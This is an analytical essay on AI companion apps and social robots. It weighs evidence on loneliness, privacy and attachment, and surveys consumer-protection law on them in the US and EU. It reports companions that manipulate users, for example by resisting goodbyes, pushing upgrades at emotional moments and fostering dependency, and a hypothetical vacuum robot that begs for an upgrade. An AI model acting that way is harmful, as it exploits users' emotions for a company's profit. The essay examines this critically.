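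The researchers found few explicit discussions of privacy, and users who feared blackmail or the sale of their data were speculating. The posts show that people reveal a great deal, but they don't show that Luka misused it. The posts also came from an English-language forum whose members chose to write in public, and the researchers knew nothing about the members' age or background. About half of the pool they sampled from was the most popular posts of 2023, the year of the role-play dispute, so angry and heartbroken users are probably over-represented. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) drew on a larger set of Reddit discussions, but these also came from people who chose to discuss the subject in public.

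### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas has also published some of the best evidence that companions help people. Silicon Canals summarises five studies from the *Journal of Consumer Research*, one of them week-long, which found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness in the short term. Much of the effect seemed to come from feeling heard. Some members of the Replika forum described similar relief, and one said confiding in a companion had made it easier to be vulnerable elsewhere. Darling would expect this, since she thinks a bond with a robot can add to a person's life.

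The longer-term findings are less encouraging. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports what researchers called initial evidence that people tended to feel more isolated after they increased their use of chatbots. Stanford University (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their chats. Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that in many cases people felt lonelier when they engaged with AI. A survey like this can't easily separate the chatbot's effects from the loneliness that led someone to use it.

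Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, is wary of treating all AI companionship as a new danger, and explains in Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026) why relationships with AI companions aren't particularly new. openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026) reports her view that controlled laboratory experiments miss how people actually use technology. That is a fair criticism of the experiments with the chatbot Jessie, which paid strangers who had no reason to care about it.

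Interviews with regular users also count against the idea that companions deceive them. The people in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* often began by saying that they knew the chatbot wasn't real, and then described the comfort it gave them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), based on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, also found that users were deeply attached to chatbots they knew weren't real. This answers critics who think users are naive, but not Darling, who has always said that people bond with machines they know to be machines. Some of the people Data & Society interviewed would have preferred a close friend or a mental health professional but didn't feel they could get either, which is the situation Turkle fears.

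In *AI Companions*, a Stanford report published in September 2026, Linthicum and colleagues call the overall effect of AI companions on people and society an open question. The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with the AI company Anthropic, and people from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also attended. The possible benefits it lists include reduced loneliness, practice at social skills and support for people with few other options. Linthicum and colleagues warn that the design features behind these benefits can also lead to dependency, isolation and manipulation. They want studies that follow users over time and more data from companies for independent researchers.

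Even a clear benefit to users wouldn't refute Darling's warnings, because a company can overcharge someone for a companion that relieves their loneliness. The more the companion helps, the more that person may pay to keep it.

### From chatbots to robots

There is much less evidence about physical robots. Reasin, a student who met Darling at Duke, was surprised to feel fond of Darling's robot dinosaur, Mr. Spaghetti. Her reaction is consistent with the mallet experiment and has the same limits as evidence.

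The lesson about company control probably carries over best to robots. Because Aibo relies on Sony's servers, an update could change a robot dog as abruptly as Luka changed Replika. Owners of early Aibos may have reacted much like the users on the Replika forum when Sony stopped repairing their robots.

The farewell study is harder to apply to robots because the tactics it examined depended on words. A robot dog could whimper or follow its owner to the door, but De Freitas and his co-authors tested only text. A company that has already sold an expensive robot also gains less from an extra minute of use than a company whose app shows advertisements. A talking robot with a monthly subscription would give its maker incentives much closer to those of companion app companies.

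A robot could be worse for privacy than Replika. Replika's users mostly chose what to type, say or upload, but a robot with cameras and microphones can also record visitors and children who never agreed to confide in it.

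## What protection does she want, and how much of it exists?

After Darling's talk at Duke, David Hoffman, a professor of cybersecurity policy, asked her how social robots and conversational AI challenge existing consumer protection. "The only way to address it is with regulation," she replied, because "no one else has an incentive to do anything." Duke Sanford also reports that she argued current laws weren't designed for technologies that act like friends while quietly collecting data or shaping behaviour.

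Darling gives very little legal detail. In the published account, she doesn't name a statute to amend, a regulator to put in charge or a sales practice to ban. She complains that no standards require designers to consider the effects of their choices, but doesn't propose any. Her book is nearly as brief. In the Literary Hub extract, she expects the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, an American pressure group, to watch for robots that manipulate children, and says adults are the trickier case.

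In 2022 Darling and Daniella DiPaola, then a colleague at MIT, drafted a conference paper on consumer protection and automated social marketing. DiPaola and Calo cite it in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* for the argument that social robots are unusually manipulative advertisers because they combine social persuasion with large-scale data collection.

Her claim that no one else has an incentive is a little too strong. In the farewell study, crude pleading made people want to quit the app, so companies have some reason to avoid it. Apple and Google can also set conditions for the apps they distribute. But the subtler hint didn't make people want to quit, and app stores take a share of many in-app purchases. Darling is probably right that the market won't stop tactics that customers don't notice or resent.

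### A robot that begs for an upgrade

In *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, Hartzog (2015) argues that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should take the lead on consumer robots, using its existing powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive trade practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, to the consumer's detriment. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh.

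Hartzog's test case is Rocco, the vacuum cleaner. After years with the family, Rocco sputters as though sick, coughs, and tells "Daddy" that it will die without a software upgrade. Hartzog doesn't apply each legal test to this case, but we can infer the argument. If Rocco would have kept working anyway, the cough is a false claim about the product. The FTC could call that deception even though nobody in the family thinks a vacuum cleaner can die. If the company is about to switch off the old software, the plea is more or less true. The FTC would then have to show unfairness, and the company would reply that the family could have said no.

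Some of the FTC's older examples would help it answer. In one, a seller takes apart a home appliance for "inspection" and won't reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract. Darling's version of *Her* is very similar. Hartzog also cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen wouldn't let a customer leave the room without signing. A companion that ignores a goodbye is a milder example, because its user can still close the app.

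Even so, Hartzog calls robots that nudge people the "murkiest" area for the FTC. Exploiting someone's attachment is harder to spot than lying to them, and harder to write a consistent rule against. He is more comfortable with the FTC policing data collection. It has acted against companies whose software displayed a fake registration page to collect personal information, and a robot that concealed its recording would be a similar case. It is less clear what the FTC could do about a robot that charms people but is open about what it is doing. Boxie, a cute robot from MIT, coaxed stories out of strangers, but it told them it was making a film and had a button for sending it away.

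A review of Hartzog's article in Jotwell, an online law journal, objected that focusing on the FTC limits him to solutions the FTC can provide. Hartzog does want other agencies involved. He also mentions Darling's earlier idea that the law might protect robots from harm because of what harming them does to people. Such a law could restrain cruel owners, but it wouldn't stop manufacturers from exploiting those owners for profit.

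DiPaola and Calo start from the customer's position rather than the company's misconduct. They define socio-digital vulnerability as people's susceptibility, in technology-mediated environments, to interference with their decisions, social lives or sense of who they are. The law usually treats vulnerability as a fixed status. For example, American law gives special protection to the data of children under 13, but not to that of a grieving adult who has grown attached to a chatbot. DiPaola and Calo think that anyone can be vulnerable at some point, and that a company can design a product to make people vulnerable.

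DiPaola and Calo therefore want more of what the legal scholar Samuel Bray calls power rules, which limit one party's power over another. For example, a law might make shops that stay open late install bulletproof windows, so that robbers have less power over shopkeepers. A law that punishes armed robbers is instead a harm rule, because it responds to the injury. For companions, DiPaola and Calo suggest letting customers pay upfront instead of subscribing. Companies would have to keep supporting features and robots that people get attached to, or plan properly for ending them and tell customers the plan before they start. Customers could sue over a wrongful withdrawal. The law could also require labels that identify artificial agents or warn about attachment.

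None of this would forbid Rocco to beg, but it would make begging less useful to the company. A company that has already received the full price has less to gain from the family's affection, though it could still sell extras. One that has promised ten years of support can't truthfully say in year four that Rocco is dying. If it cut Rocco off, the family could sue. DiPaola and Calo compare such a suit to old lawsuits against people who broke up a marriage, a doctrine they admit is outmoded. They don't say how long support should last or what a lost companion is worth, so a legislator would still have to do most of the drafting.

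### The law in December 2026

In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and didn't check ages properly, according to a 2026 report by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The authority also asked Luka how it handled data when developing the model behind the app. Luka could comply with data protection law on all these points and still interrupt an intimate conversation with an offer.

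Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, reports that the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint against Replika with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025. They alleged that its bots urged users to upgrade at especially emotional or sexually charged moments, and sent blurred "romantic" images that led to a sales screen. They also accused the company of misrepresenting research and using testimonials from people who didn't exist. Replika didn't respond to Time's requests for comment. The complaint shows how Hartzog's approach might work, but the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

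In September 2025 the FTC opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they protect children. The questions cover much of what worries Darling, but in issuing these orders the FTC didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law or require them to change their products.

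New York's companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. New York requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California also requires a suicide protocol, and its operators must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. For users they know are minors, they must also provide a reminder every three hours and protection from sexual content. Californians injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft of SB 243 included a clause closer to Darling's argument, which legislators dropped. It would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use.

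Both states' laws cover systems that simulate a human-like relationship. A talking robot could qualify, but a robot dog that only barks probably wouldn't.

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that legislation on companion chatbots also fails to address advertising inside conversations. He would ban undisclosed promotion in exchanges that users reasonably take to be personal. The ban would cover Darling's reading robot if it slipped "Happy Meal" into a lesson on a sponsor's behalf, but not Rocco, whose request is plainly a sales pitch.

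The EU comes nearer to banning manipulation itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits AI systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that AI companions already violate the ban on manipulation, but they doubt it will protect people well. It isn't clear what counts as purposeful manipulation, and loneliness and grief aren't vulnerabilities under the Act.

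The harm threshold may be the bigger obstacle. Under the European Commission's guidelines, harm can be psychological or financial, so a user who went bankrupt over a companion might have a case. But Replika's yearly subscription cost about $60 when DiPaola and Calo wrote. It would be hard to call one unwanted subscription significant harm, even if a company sold a million of them.

SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC also think the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is out of date for digital products, but it may be more useful than they suggest. It already forbids traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if the consumer doesn't buy. Rocco's plea is nearly the same tactic, although Rocco is a vacuum cleaner and not a trader with a livelihood. The directive also bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy things.

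A 2019 EU directive on digital content addresses withdrawal of service by letting customers end a contract if the company makes the service significantly worse. Theodore could use it to end his contract with Samantha's maker, but he wants to keep her.

The 2026 report's proposals would go further. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and found that Replika had strong guardrails but still fostered dependency. They want the AI Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation, even without physical harm. They also want to make it easier for victims to prove their case and claim compensation. They think the planned Digital Fairness Act should ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation.

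| Measure | Emotional sales pressure | Data collection | Withdrawal of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's fine on Luka | No | Yes | No |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika | Alleged, with no duty on the FTC to act | Not a main allegation | No |
| FTC inquiry | Asks how companies profit from engagement | Asks how companies use it | No |
| California and New York companion laws | No, mainly disclosure and safety | No | No |
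| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only where significant harm is likely | No | No |
| 2026 proposals from Sciences Po and BEUC | Yes, if legislators adopt them | Partly, through limits on personalisation | Not among the main proposals |

Darling's complaint that the law wasn't designed for these products is strongest when a company withdraws a companion, because even in the EU users can leave but have no way to keep the companion. It is weakest on data, because Italy fined Luka under a general privacy law that predates the current generation of chatbots.

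### What lessons can and can't change

If legislators are slow, schools could teach children to be wary. At Duke, Darling described a study of children's trust in a robot. It is almost certainly one from DiPaola's master's thesis, *How does my robot know who I am?* (2021). Darling was one of the thesis's readers, and MIT Media Lab's *Impact of Education on Child-Robot Relationships* lists her on the project.

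Seventy-five American children in the fourth and fifth grades, mostly aged nine to eleven, lived with a Jibo for about eight weeks in early 2021. Eighteen had no lessons. The others took a six-week online course, in three groups of 19. One group learned to program Jibo. Another studied how social robots work and affect society, with lessons on face recognition, biased algorithms, data privacy and software that reads emotions. The last group had a shortened version of both.

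DiPaola measured closeness by showing the children seven pairs of circles, from entirely separate to almost overlapping, and asking which pair best represented them and Jibo. The average answer was 4.1 out of 7 at the start and 4.4 at the end, with no significant difference between the groups. Children who took only the society course felt closer to Jibo halfway through than at the start. The lessons also didn't change how often children used the robot or how lifelike they found it. However, all three taught groups got better at identifying what Jibo could do, while the untaught group didn't.

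Trust was the exception, as children who had taken the society course, alone or with programming, rated Jibo as less trustworthy than the rest did (U = 487.5, p = 0.028). If all 75 children answered, a randomly chosen child without the course would rate Jibo as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen child with it about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50 per cent. Darling calls this "a slight difference", which is fair.

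The result needs some caution. DiPaola predicted it, which counts in its favour, but it rests on one question among many measures, and the others showed no such effect. She also formed the groups partly according to when families were free. Children who couldn't make the class times or didn't want the course went into the untaught group, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also doesn't cleanly separate ethics from mechanics, because the society course taught plenty of technology and the programming course had a class on ethical design.

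More importantly for Darling's argument, Jibo never tried to sell the children anything, so we can't tell whether a child who trusts a robot less would resist its sales pitch or feel just as close to it and give in. The children needed no lessons to switch Jibo off. They did so about 20 times each on average, and privacy was among the most common reasons they gave. Switching a robot off protects against its camera, but it helps less against the fear of losing a companion.

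### Useful companions and willing adults

Rules that protect people from companions could also deprive them of good ones. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. DiPaola and Calo see a similar problem in Italy's 2023 order against Replika, which they think focused on children and overlooked adults who were attached to their companions. However much the order contributed to Luka's change to the app, when regulators order a company to fix something, they should at least ask what existing users will lose.

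A duty to keep supporting robots also has drawbacks. Jibo's maker went out of business, and a law can't make a bankrupt company run servers. A start-up facing ten years of obligations might never launch, or might charge a price that only richer households can afford. Planning for the end of support seems more realistic than requiring support forever. The Jibos in DiPaola's study belonged to MIT, which operated them itself, so a robot can outlast its manufacturer if someone else can run it.

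Some adults want the product, and Darling writes that adults often "choose" to be manipulated, particularly when they expect to benefit. Andrew Ferguson, who took over the FTC in January 2025, had objected the previous autumn to regulating targeted adverts for the emotional harm they might cause. Chow reports that he wrote, "lawmakers and regulators should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses." This is a serious objection to any law that tries to limit how attached someone may become to a chatbot.

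It is less convincing against a law about selling. A regulator could ban upgrade offers in the middle of an erotic or tearful conversation without taking any view on the relationship. It could also adapt the American rule on door-to-door sales, which gives buyers three days to change their minds. Darling hasn't proposed either measure. They wouldn't stop a determined adult from spending too much, but they would help people who receive offers when they are emotional.

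Disclosure interferes least with adults' choices, which may be why California and New York rely on it heavily. But many users already know that their companion isn't human. DiPaola and Calo also concede, in a footnote to their proposal for labels, that transparency doesn't seem to work as well with social agents.

Telling people about the company that sells a robot should work better than telling them about the machine. Before buying a robot dog, people could learn what the cloud service will cost in the fourth year, how long the company will support the robot, and who can see the pictures from its cameras.
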